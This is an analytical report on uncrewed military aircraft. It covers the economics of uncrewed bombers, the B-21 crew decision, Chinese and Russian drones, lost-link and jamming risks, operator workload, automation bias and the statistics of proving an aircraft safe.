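The information a bomber takes off with is also older by the time it reaches its target than a cruise missile's. In 2025, B-2 stealth bombers flew from Missouri to attack Iranian nuclear sites and back, a round trip of about 37 hours, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider* (2026). They would have reached their targets roughly 18 hours after take-off. A cruise missile flying 1,000 miles at 500 miles an hour arrives two hours after launch. In the extra 16 hours, a launcher can move or two governments can agree a ceasefire.

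Unlike a missile, an uncrewed bomber has to fly home, so it needs landing gear, fuel for the return and, on long missions, a tanker. On a 37-hour mission it would have to take fuel from a boom several times, whereas the X-47B took fuel once, from a drogue.

### When missiles are cheaper

The case for a reusable bomber is that it can drop cheap bombs on many missions. The B-21 Raider, the U.S. Air Force's new stealth bomber, has a target average price of $692 million in 2022 dollars, according to the service's *B-21 Raider makes public debut*. Assume, for illustration, that a bomber costs $700 million, carries 16 guided bombs at $50,000 each, and costs $5 million per mission in fuel, maintenance and tanker support. Assume also that a long-range missile costs $2 million and that each bomb or missile destroys one target.

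A bomber mission then costs $5.8 million and replaces $32 million worth of missiles, saving $26.2 million, so the bomber pays for itself after about 27 missions. If the enemy shoots it down on a fraction q of missions, it lasts 1/q missions on average, so it is worth buying only if q is below about 1 in 27, or 3.7 percent.

| Aircraft | Missions to pay for itself | Highest loss rate that still saves money |
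|---|---|---|
| Crewed bomber, $700 million, 16 bombs | 27 | 3.7% |
| Uncrewed version, 5 percent cheaper | 25 | 3.9% |
| Uncrewed bomber at half the price, 16 bombs | 13 | 7.5% |
| Uncrewed bomber at half the price, 8 bombs | 33 | 3.0% |

*Illustrative comparison with $2 million missiles.*

Removing the crew hardly changes the result unless the aircraft also becomes much cheaper. Halving the price helps a great deal, but if designers achieve that by halving the payload, the uncrewed bomber does worse than the crewed one. The calculation excludes the crew lives saved, which may be the best reason to remove the crew. It also excludes the aircraft that launch the missiles and the missiles that the enemy shoots down. Counting either would favour the bomber.

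Kendall ran into the same problem as secretary of the Air Force. In December 2021 he announced plans for an uncrewed bomber that would have a range comparable to the B-21's and might accompany it. He wanted it to cost at most half as much as the B-21, which Air & Space Forces Magazine calculated as under $356 million. By July 2022 he had dropped the idea. He told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force scraps B-21 drone wingman concept*, that removing the crew can make a small aircraft much cheaper, but that the crew account for only a small fraction of a large aircraft's cost.

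Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute argued that a drone escorting a bomber all the way from Missouri to the South China Sea would need the bomber's range, speed and stealth, or it would give the group away. In *B-21 Cannot Go It Alone*, he recommended launching smaller and cheaper drones from ships, aircraft or troops near the target, where they could jam radars or act as decoys.

Missiles are the better buy for a short war, a few fixed targets, or defences strong enough to shoot down one bomber in twenty. Bombers are better when there are hundreds of targets, or when a target is so deep underground that only a very heavy bomb will reach it. In the strikes on Iran, B-2s dropped 30,000-pound bombs, far heavier than anything an ordinary cruise missile can carry.

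Air forces also combine crewed bombers with uncrewed missiles. The B-52, an American bomber from the 1960s, is too easy to detect to fly over modern defences, so its crew launch missiles from outside them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *After the B-52?*. The crew fly the long, fairly safe part of the mission, and the missiles cover the rest. An uncrewed bomber has to improve on both this arrangement and the crewed B-21.

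### Two pilots for the B-21

From the beginning, the Pentagon wanted the B-21 to be able to fly without a crew. A memo from that time directed the Air Force to develop a long-range bomber "capable of manned and unmanned operations". This requirement is one of the few still legible in a heavily censored inspector general's report from September 2015, which TWZ obtained two years later.

The requirement could mean anything from a working uncrewed mode to some spare space and wiring. The latter seems closer, because an Air Force spokesperson said in 2022 that the aircraft was "provisioned for the possibility" of flying without a crew but that nobody had decided to do so, according to SpaceWar.

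The next argument was about who should sit in the second of the B-21's two seats. In August 2025, General Thomas Bussiere, then head of the command that runs the American bomber fleet, proposed replacing one of the pilots with a weapon systems officer, a specialist in sensors, weapons and electronic warfare. The B-2 flies with two pilots, while the B-1 and B-52 carry weapon systems officers in addition to two pilots. In a memo, Bussiere wrote that the B-21 would demand skills including battle management and "agile replanning in combat".

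TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* took the proposal as a strong sign that the B-21 was already highly automated, since a lone pilot would need help on very long flights. The inference is reasonable, but the Air Force has not confirmed it. The proposal also fits the strengths and weaknesses of software, since Bussiere wanted to shift human effort from flying, which software does well, to replanning and managing sensors, where it is less proven.

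On 9 July 2026 the Air Force chose a crew of two pilots for the B-21, with very little explanation. *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement* states that two pilots best suit the aircraft's "mission profile", based on an analysis of its capabilities. The service also wants to keep the combat experience of its weapon systems officers, so it will send some of them to pilot training and then to the B-21. If that works, the B-21 would have pilots with many of the skills Bussiere asked for.

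General Stephen Davis, Bussiere's successor, had hinted at the reasoning in January. He said the Air Force had the same debate over the B-2 and settled on two pilots partly because the aircraft was so expensive and the service was buying so few, according to *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (Trevithick, 2026). In The Aviationist's view, the length of the missions made the choice fairly straightforward. One pilot can sleep while the other flies, and both can be at the controls for refuelling and the attack.

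With Bussiere's crew, a weapon systems officer with some emergency flying training would have had to look after the aircraft, with help from software, whenever the pilot slept. The Air Force evidently preferred a second pilot, which suggests that it does not yet trust automation to make up for the officer's limited training for hours at a time. But caution about a $700 million aircraft may have influenced the decision as much as any known weakness in the software.

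The debate is weaker evidence about flying with nobody aboard, because both options kept two people in the cockpit. Part of the reason for having a second pilot is to keep the first one alive, and that reason disappears when the cockpit is empty. The price of the aircraft is a reason for caution with or without a crew.

The Air Force has not ruled out later flying the B-21 with a single pilot or no crew. TWZ suggested that an uncrewed B-21 could attack places where rescuers would have little hope of reaching a crew who had bailed out, or move between bases when no crew was available. Moving between bases is much easier because it needs no decisions about targets or defences, and it would let the service gain experience before risking the aircraft in combat. TWZ called fully uncrewed operations "very aspirational", partly because of the danger of sending such a valuable and secret aircraft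 out alone.

For now the Air Force is working to get the crewed version into service. Cook (2026) reports in *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone* that a B-21 dropped a weapon for the first time in early November 2026, the week before the Air Force announced it. The weapon was conventional, although the bomber will also carry nuclear ones. Engineers had simulated the test for thousands of hours and used the results to predict the weapon's path.

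The first B-21s should enter service at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027. Only two of the six planned test aircraft are flying, and Trevithick (2026), in *B-21 Raider Has Released Its First Weapon*, called the timetable aggressive. That schedule leaves little room to test an uncrewed mode as well.

### Armed drones that fly now

Collaborative combat aircraft offer the best American evidence on uncrewed jets with weapons. The first two types are in production. Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert in July 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). General Atomics' YFQ-42A launched a missile from an internal bay that November. By December, four of the aircraft were taking part in their largest evaluation so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* (2026).

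Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the aircraft's target was digital. The shot therefore tested whether the YFQ-42A could safely carry and launch a missile much more than whether it could find and identify an enemy.

The Air Force has only partly explained who authorises a shot. According to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026), it said that earlier flights with dummy weapons had checked whether the aircraft carried out "operator commands" precisely. This implies that a person gives the command to fire, but leaves open whether that person would be a pilot in a nearby fighter or an operator on the ground, and how much they could see before agreeing. A fighter pilot a few miles away may have sensors trained on the same target, while the supervisor of an uncrewed bomber could be thousands of miles away, with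 only the pictures the bomber can send.

China already has a stealthy uncrewed strike aircraft, the GJ-11, in service. In November 2026 Chinese state television reported that the GJ-11 had hit its target with the first round in its first live-fire strike. New footage also promoted its ability to work with crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters, according to Newdick (2026) in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*. One hit reported by state television is weak evidence of how the aircraft would perform against working air defences.

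The GJ-11 may not be very autonomous either. Its operators control the whole flight from a transportable cabin and send instructions to manage the aircraft's attitude, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). If so, they do more of the flying than the MQ-25's operators. The GJ-11 is also much smaller than a bomber. A Chinese commentator put its take-off weight at over 10 tons in Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026), while a fully loaded B-2 weighs about 150 tons.

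Two Chinese drones come closer to a bomber's size, but China has not acknowledged either. A satellite photographed both at a test base near Malan, in Xinjiang, on 26 March 2026. One has a wingspan of about 173 feet, roughly the same as a B-2's, and the other about 137 feet, according to TWZ's *China’s Massive Stealth Flying Wings Spotted Together At Secretive Test Base*. Photographs from September show the larger one in the air, and the smaller one also appears to be flying.

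Outside observers can only guess at their purpose. They call the larger one the WZ-X and the smaller one the GJ-X, after China's prefixes for reconnaissance and attack drones respectively, so the nicknames reflect guesses about each aircraft's role. Newdick and Rogoway (2026) argued in *China's Huge WZ-X Stealth Drone's Strange Wing Configuration Confirmed* that the WZ-X's long, narrow outer wings reduce drag at high altitude and suit surveillance, though they could not rule out a strike role.

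The GJ-X looks heavier, and some observers describe it as an uncrewed stealth bomber. TWZ's *China’s Huge ‘GJ-X’ Stealth Drone Appears To Have Been Spotted* said reconnaissance was perhaps more likely. Wingspan is a poor guide to payload, as the Global Hawk and the KC-135 show. A photograph of an open weapons bay or a bomb test would be much better evidence that it is a bomber.

Official descriptions can also mislead. Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, presented the CH-7, a smaller flying wing, as an aircraft for "high-intensity combat". Trevithick (2026), in *China's Largest Publicly Disclosed Stealth Flying Wing Showcased At Zhuhai Airshow*, expected it to be mainly a surveillance aircraft that might also carry weapons. State media give it a maximum take-off weight of eight tons. At that weight it could drop a few small bombs or find ships for missiles to attack, but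 not carry a bomber's load.

Russia's main candidate is the S-70 Okhotnik, a large flying wing that first flew in 2019 and has flown alongside the crewed Su-57 fighter. Russia lost one over Ukraine in 2024, but it is unclear whether any are in regular service. In the blog post *Беспилотники для Су-57* ("Drones for the Su-57"), Antipov discusses two other stealthy drones, the S-71K and S-71M, which the fighter would launch in flight. These drones would depend on a crewed aircraft for part of their journey, as an air-launched cruise missile does.

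### The bomber after the B-52

The U.S. Air Force may soon have to consider again whether to take the crew out of a long-range bomber. *U.S. to Analyze Options for New Bomber* (Liang, 2026) reports that the service asked Congress for $1 million in the 2027 fiscal year to begin studying whether to keep improving the B-52, design a new heavy bomber or do both. The Air Force has 76 B-52s, and upgrades including new engines and radar should keep them flying into the 2050s. The first year's money would pay for planning and a list of features a new bomber should have.

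The study's published scope neither includes nor rules out an uncrewed design. The Air Force's budget documents did not specify any design, as TWZ noted in *USAF Is Going To Explore What Will Finally Replace The B-52*. TWZ suggested a blended-wing aircraft that might be paired with plans for the next tanker, which would revive a little of the 2009 idea of using one airframe for several heavy missions. Mark Gunzinger, a retired colonel who flew the B-52, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he expected the options to include further changes to the B-52, a new aircraft to carry large numbers of cruise missiles, and dozens more B-21s. He did not describe any of them as uncrewed.

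The missile carrier would be the easiest of these to fly without a crew, because it could stay outside enemy defences and fly much like an airliner, and people could choose every target before launch. But its crew would be in less danger than a B-21's, and Kendall's argument about cost would apply fully to it. The Air Force would gain more by taking the crew out of a bomber that flies over the enemy's defences, where software would have to replan, identify targets and decide when to turn back.

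## Keeping command when links fail

A crew that loses radio contact can still assess the situation and change its plan, but an uncrewed aircraft has only its software and its last instructions. Jamming can stop an aircraft that needs a link to do its job, and the aircraft's own transmissions may reveal its position to the enemy. An aircraft that needs no link avoids both dangers, but its commanders cannot always call it back.

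In 2009 the U.S. Air Force assumed that people would need "agile, redundant, interoperable and robust" command and control to supervise uncrewed aircraft. Its planners wanted protected communications for the Predator and Reaper by 2014. In December 2009, The Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had recorded Predator video with $26 software.

An aircraft can also receive a broadcast, such as a recall order, without transmitting anything the enemy could detect. But commanders won't know whether the message arrived unless the aircraft breaks radio silence to reply.

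### Half a second behind

Many long-range links go through geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator at a height of about 35,800 kilometres. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so even on the shortest path a command needs

2 × 35,800 km ÷ 300,000 km/s ≈ 0.24 seconds

to go up to the satellite and down to the aircraft. An operator who reacts to a picture has to wait for the picture first, which doubles the delay to about 0.48 seconds. If a tanker and a receiver are drifting together at one metre per second, they move about half a metre before any correction can arrive. That is twice the capture radius in the American drogue trials. The operator's own reactions and the time needed to compress the video could easily bring the total to more than a second.

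Satellites in low orbit remove most of the delay. At a height of 550 kilometres, the trip up and down takes less than 4 milliseconds when the satellite is overhead, though routing the signal across the ground adds more. The Navy used such satellites to control an MQ-25 from a carrier in October. But they don't shorten the operator's reaction time, so the aircraft still needs its own computer to hold position behind a tanker. For slower decisions, such as choosing another airfield, a one-second delay hardly matters.

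### Why a recall is harder to jam than video

A jammer has a big advantage over a satellite because it is so much closer. Radio power falls with the square of distance. If a jammer and a satellite transmit with equal strength, the ratio of jamming to signal at the aircraft is

J/S = (distance to satellite ÷ distance to jammer)²

With the satellite 36,000 kilometres away and the jammer 200 kilometres away, the jamming is 32,400 times stronger than the satellite's signal. A dish that points up at the satellite and picks up little from below might cut this by a factor of 10,000, which still leaves the jamming about three times as strong as the signal.

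Engineers can protect a signal from jamming by spreading it over a much wider band of frequencies than it needs. The gain is roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate. In a 20-megahertz band, live video at two million bits per second gains a factor of 10, while a recall message at 100 bits per second gains a factor of 200,000. A jammer could therefore block the video but not the recall message, although a stronger or closer one might block both.

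Unreliable links favour aircraft that fly themselves and need people only for a few short decisions. However, a person who approves an attack usually wants to see the target, and pictures take far more data to send than the approval itself. The bomber could send one still image instead of video, but the approval would then be less informed.

Transmitting is also dangerous for a stealthy aircraft. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance because the pulse travels out and back, while the aircraft's own transmission travels one way and weakens only with the square. Enemy receivers may therefore detect an aircraft that their radars miss. A receiver that measures direction to within one degree can place an aircraft 200 kilometres away to within about 3.5 kilometres sideways, and a second receiver elsewhere gives the distance. Narrow beams and short bursts make detection harder, which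 is another reason to keep messages short.

### Ten hours without satellites

Jammers can also block satellite navigation, whose signals are very weak by the time they reach the aircraft. The aircraft then relies on its inertial sensors. Gyroscopes measure rotation, accelerometers measure changes in speed, and a computer adds up the readings to work out where the aircraft has gone.

Small errors add up too. An accelerometer that is wrong by one ten-thousandth of the strength of gravity would, on a simple calculation, put the aircraft more than 600 kilometres out of place after ten hours:

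error = ½ × 0.00098 m/s² × (36,000 s)² ≈ 635 km

Real systems do much better because of the shape of the Earth. The computer uses its estimated position to work out which way is down. If the estimate is wrong, the computer counts a small part of gravity as acceleration, which pulls the estimate back towards the true position. The error swings back and forth about every 84 minutes instead of growing, and in this example never exceeds about 1.3 kilometres.

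The gyroscopes cause a slower and more persistent error. If they drift by 0.01 degrees an hour, the computer's estimate of "down" tilts by about that much each hour. One-sixtieth of a degree on the Earth's surface is one nautical mile, so the position is wrong by roughly 0.6 nautical miles after an hour and six nautical miles (about 11 kilometres) after ten hours.

An aircraft can tolerate that drift while cruising over an ocean, but not when it has to meet another aircraft, land or release a weapon. If a tanker and a receiver have each drifted six nautical miles in unrelated directions, each would typically be about 8.5 miles from where the other expects it. They would need radar or a short-range radio signal to find each other, and an enemy might detect either. A transport has to find a runway to within a few metres, and a bomber has to correct its position estimate before it passes coordinates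 to a bomb.

Each aircraft can fix its position on the way. Matching the ground to a stored map, as the early Tomahawk did, works well over hills but not over the sea. A star tracker, such as the one on the B-2, compares the directions of stars with a catalogue and works over water if there is no cloud above the aircraft. A long-range aircraft could use stars over the ocean, then radar or terrain near the coast.

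Spoofing is worse than jamming because the aircraft receives a false position and may navigate by it. Inertial sensors can reveal the problem if the satellite position suddenly moves 50 kilometres and the inertial position doesn't. But a careful spoofer would shift the position slowly enough to look like ordinary drift.

### What to do when nobody answers

Engineers have to choose an aircraft's lost-link behaviour, meaning what it does when contact with its operators fails. The usual choices are to return to base, loiter (circle and wait), continue the mission or divert to another airfield. All of them can go wrong:

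| Behaviour | Tanker | Transport | Bomber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Receivers arrive and find no fuel | Troops go without supplies after a brief radio fault | The enemy can defeat an attack with a jammer |
| Loiter | Burns the fuel it was bringing | May run too low on fuel to reach either airfield | Circles within reach of enemy missiles |
| Continue | May wait in the wrong place if the receivers' plans have changed | May land on a strip that the enemy has captured | May attack after its commanders have cancelled the order |
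| Divert | Receivers don't know where it has gone | Delivers cargo to a place with nobody to unload it | Brings weapons and secret equipment to an unprepared airfield |

*What can go wrong with each lost-link behaviour.*

The best response to a lost link changes during the flight. If a tanker loses its link while a fighter is taking fuel, the tanker should fly straight and level until the fighter disconnects, because a sudden turn for home could tear off the hose. After that, it could keep to its planned track until a set time. Pilots within a few miles could also give it simple instructions over a short-range radio, so it could still have some supervision without its satellite link.

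A transport that loses its link can reasonably loiter for a few minutes, because many interruptions are short. After that, it could continue only if somebody at the strip signals that the runway is clear. An aircraft with a casualty aboard should usually fly on to the hospital even without a link, because the patient may die if it returns to the collection point.

The choice between continuing and returning after losing the link is hardest for the bomber. Suppose that commanders cancel 1 percent of attacks after take-off and the enemy cuts the link on 30 percent of missions, independently of each other. Out of 1,000 missions, 300 lose their link. If those bombers all continue, three carry out attacks that their commanders wanted to stop. If they all return, 297 wanted attacks do not happen. Continuing is the better rule only if one unwanted attack does less harm than the loss of 99 wanted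 ones. That may be true when the target is a bridge in the middle of a war. It is much less likely if the attacks were cancelled after a ceasefire, and with nuclear weapons this comparison does not apply at all.

The odds would also shift once the enemy knew the rule. If bombers always turned back when jammed, defenders would buy jammers. Commanders could instead let a bomber attack only if it had received confirmation within the previous hour. Jamming early in the flight would then not stop the attack, but the enemy would have a strong reason to jam during the hour before it.

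A crewed bomber can miss a recall too, but its crew might guess that something has changed if, for example, they see civilian aircraft flying normally over a city that was supposed to be under attack.

### Aircraft that did not come home

An ordinary software fault can make lost-link behaviour fail. In August 2010 a U.S. Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and should have flown back to its base. Instead it flew about 23 miles on the wrong course and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

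A more damaging loss came in December 2011, when Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170, a secret American stealth drone. American officials said its operators had lost control of it because of a malfunction. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists had jammed its link, which made it switch to autopilot, and then made it land in Iran by feeding it false satellite signals that placed it at its base in Afghanistan.

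The first half of this account is plausible, but the second is more doubtful because American military receivers can use encrypted signals that are very hard to imitate. The aircraft also came down well inside Iran, so a good inertial system would have shown a position far from the false one. But that protects the aircraft only if the software compares the two positions and uses the right one. In 2012 researchers at the University of Texas misled a small helicopter drone with false signals, though the drone used unencrypted civilian signals.

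Whatever brought the RQ-170 down, Iran got a stealth aircraft to study and later showed drones that closely resembled it. An uncrewed bomber would be a far bigger prize. Designers could make the bomber destroy itself if it strays, but a software fault could then destroy a $700 million aircraft on its way home.

Videos from eastern Ukraine on 5 October 2024 showed a Russian fighter, probably an Su-57, following a Russian S-70 drone and shooting it down with a missile near Kostiantynivka. Russia has not publicly explained the incident. The likeliest explanation is that its operators had lost control of the drone as it headed into Ukrainian-held territory. Ukrainian troops still recovered the wreckage, along with the remains of what looked like a glide bomb.

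The United States had done the same thing 15 years earlier. In September 2009 operators lost contact with an armed Reaper over Afghanistan as it flew towards Tajikistan. An F-15E hit the Reaper's engine with a missile. The link then came back, and the operators steered the falling aircraft into a mountain.

In both cases a friendly fighter was close enough to catch the drone. An uncrewed bomber might lose its link thousands of miles from the nearest friendly fighter, and sending a crewed escort all the way would risk the lives that the uncrewed aircraft was meant to protect.

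### One operator, many aircraft

Even with a perfect link, an operator's attention is limited. The 2009 planners imagined one pilot directing a swarm of aircraft, and the staff savings they hoped for depended on something similar. If each aircraft needs a one-minute decision every ten minutes, six aircraft take up 60 percent of the operator's time and ten take up all of it.

The operator runs into trouble well before ten because the requests don't arrive neatly spaced. If they come at random and each takes exactly one minute, a standard result from the study of queues gives the average wait before the operator can start on a request:

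average wait = ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ)) minutes

Here ρ is the fraction of time that the operator is busy.

| Aircraft | Operator's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 13 seconds |
| 6 | 60% | 45 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing |

*Illustrative waits for a one-minute decision.*

Experiments suggest a similar limit. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 42 U.S. Navy personnel to redirect simulated cruise missiles in flight. Each person managed 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Performance fell significantly at 16, and the researchers suggested that operators start to do badly when they are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. On the figures above, an operator would reach that threshold with seven aircraft. The number would be lower if the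 decisions were harder than picking a new target for a missile, or if the operator had other work.

Assuming that requests arrive at random is also optimistic for a group of bombers. When a hidden radar switches on, all six may need a decision in the same minute. The last one then waits five minutes, flying about 42 miles at 500 miles an hour. Tankers and transports on separate routes are less likely to need help all at once, although bad weather at a shared airfield could cause this too.

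The obvious remedy is to ask the operator for fewer and broader decisions. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback", giving high-level directives to an uncrewed FQ-44 (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). A pilot who is also flying a fighter has no time to steer another aircraft in detail. Broader orders require less attention because the software makes more of the choices, but the operator then knows less about why the aircraft acts as it does.

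### When people trust the screen

A human on the loop helps only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have found that people often don't, a tendency called automation bias. They may miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow its advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*. Students did a simple simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some with only the ordinary gauges. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

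Experience does not reliably prevent this bias. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, all the airline pilots responded to a false engine fire warning by shutting the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing unusual. This is weaker evidence of bias than the students' errors, because shutting down an engine that may be on fire is defensible, but it does show how strongly a single message can influence a pilot.

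Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the advice slightly, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Most participants were members of the public, so soldiers with months of training on one system might behave differently. Still, the pattern suggests that a short introductory course could be worse than no course at all.

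This problem killed three allied airmen in the Iraq war in 2003. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify targets and fire at them automatically. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado as it returned to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry, the aircraft's identification equipment was probably not working. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace and only about a minute to decide whether to fire.

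Ten days later, Patriots shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018), crews had kept their launchers on standby after the first accident. When the computer displayed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The system was still set to fire automatically, so it launched the missiles once the launchers were ready. People were watching and could have intervened, but they did not understand that the order would allow the system to fire.

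The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that friendly flights had far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots defended. Even if the computer had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of 13 warnings, or nearly a third, would have been false.

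The same arithmetic applies to an uncrewed bomber searching a city for a few mobile launchers, with thousands of ordinary trucks in place of the friendly aircraft. Its supervisor would see only what the link could carry and, if several bombers reported targets at once, would have less time per aircraft than the Patriot crew had. Approval under those conditions may add little protection, and may leave the supervisor legally answerable for a decision the software had in practice already made.

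### A new command for uncrewed forces

Supervision also depends on who gives the orders. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a law that would permit, but not require, a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from all the services, either in one region or for one kind of work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that the idea was partly inspired by Ukraine and Russia, which have each created a separate force for uncrewed systems.

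On 29 June Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, created a single manager to buy and develop most uncrewed systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives the manager authority over aircraft in groups 1 to 3 of the Pentagon's classification, which weigh up to 1,320 pounds, but excludes current major programmes. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026), this leaves out collaborative combat aircraft, while a different manager oversees the B-21.

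The Caravan and every tanker, military transport and bomber in the earlier sections are far above the weight limit. But the manager also has authority over autonomy software and sets technical standards for uncrewed systems across the department. A future uncrewed tanker might therefore have to use control interfaces that the manager chose, even though another office bought it. The manager has no power over how commanders use forces in operations. In August, the Navy added its own manager for robotic and autonomous systems, who will work alongside the Pentagon's, according to its *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026).

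On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers to buy equipment and develop forces that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up a component command to work under it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Southern Command, which covers Latin America, already has a much smaller organisation with almost the same name, according to MeriTalk.

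A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to build the new command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set the timetable in a one-page memo on 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, made public two days later:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
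| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about the command's proposed powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The last date is the least certain. According to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026), a new combatant command needs authority from Congress, and the money to start this one is supposed to come from a budget bill that may not pass. Under the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if there is no new law. Delegation might produce a working headquarters, but probably a weaker one than Hegseth described.

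None of these announcements assigns tankers, transports or bombers to the command. Its approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a weapon than the weapon costs. That mission describes large numbers of cheap drones and hardly fits a tanker-sized aircraft. The air force's heavy aircraft also already answer to other commands, so they will most likely stay there.

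The Senate's version could cover much more. Its text, as quoted by the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA, 2026), would give the command "all functions relating to robotic and autonomous systems". Read literally, this includes an uncrewed tanker. It also creates a problem for optionally crewed aircraft, because a C-130J might change commands when it switched from flying with pilots to flying without them, even if its cargo, route and mechanics stayed the same.

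AFA, which promotes air and space power, asked the Senate to drop the proposal. Its leaders argued that engineers developing uncrewed aircraft should work with those developing other aircraft, and that a separate command would slow both development and use. David Deptula, a retired general who heads its research institute, warned of a "new seam in command and control" between the people who run the machines and the commanders who have to win the battle.

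In Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*, Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities said the proposed command would duplicate work done elsewhere. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute predicted that it would act as a sales team for robots. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center feared that troops who depend on autonomous systems would lose the skills to fight without them when an enemy disrupts those systems.

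The Senate committee's staff drew on Replicator, an earlier Pentagon effort to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and concluded that somebody had to organise such forces before handing them to commanders. That argument is fair for small drones, which no service has traditionally owned, but weak for tankers and transports, which already have a command that trains their crews, schedules their flights and knows their customers.

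Deptula's seam would matter most when a link fails. If one command owned an uncrewed tanker and another owned the bombers that needed its fuel, both would have to know in advance how long the tanker would wait on its track without contact and where it would go afterwards, because a bomber crew with two hours of fuel left could not ask either headquarters.

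## Showing that a large uncrewed aircraft is safe enough

Before an air force lets a heavy aircraft fly with nobody aboard, its engineers must show that it will rarely crash, that it can cope with failures nobody planned for, and that it won't endanger people on the ground or in other aircraft. The obvious first step is to count accidents in test flights, which takes a very long time.

### Three hundred thousand clean hours

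Suppose an aircraft has a chance p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of N trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^N ≈ exp(−pN)

If a failure rate of p would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time, engineers can rule out that rate with 95 percent confidence. The chance of a clean record is about exp(−pN), and exp(−3) is about 0.05, so the highest failure rate they can't rule out is about 3/N.

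Showing that an aircraft suffers fewer than one loss per 100,000 flight hours therefore takes about 300,000 hours without a loss. Twenty test aircraft, each flying 500 hours a year, would need 30 years. Showing that an automatic boom causes damage in fewer than one contact in 10,000 is much more practical, because it takes about 30,000 contacts without damage. Ten tankers, each making 1,000 contacts a year, would finish in three years, and they could do it on ordinary missions with a crew aboard.

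Existing records are far shorter than needed to show that a large uncrewed aircraft is safe enough. All 18 attempts in the American drogue trials succeeded, which rules out only failure rates above about 15 percent. The MQ-25 prototype's 125 flight hours rule out only loss rates above about one per 42 hours.

A single loss during the test raises the required flying time from 300,000 hours to about 474,000. Even an aircraft that is twice as safe as the target has only a 22 percent chance of flying 300,000 hours without a loss, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74 percent chance.

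The calculation also assumes that the aircraft stays the same. When engineers update the software, they have to argue that the hours flown before the update still count, and that argument depends on what they changed.

### How often today's aircraft crash

A sensible target would be based on the accident rate of the aircraft that the uncrewed one replaces. The U.S. Air Force records a Class A mishap when an accident kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million. In fiscal year 2023, its crewed aircraft had 1.18 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours and its uncrewed aircraft had 2.91, according to Air Force Times (2024).

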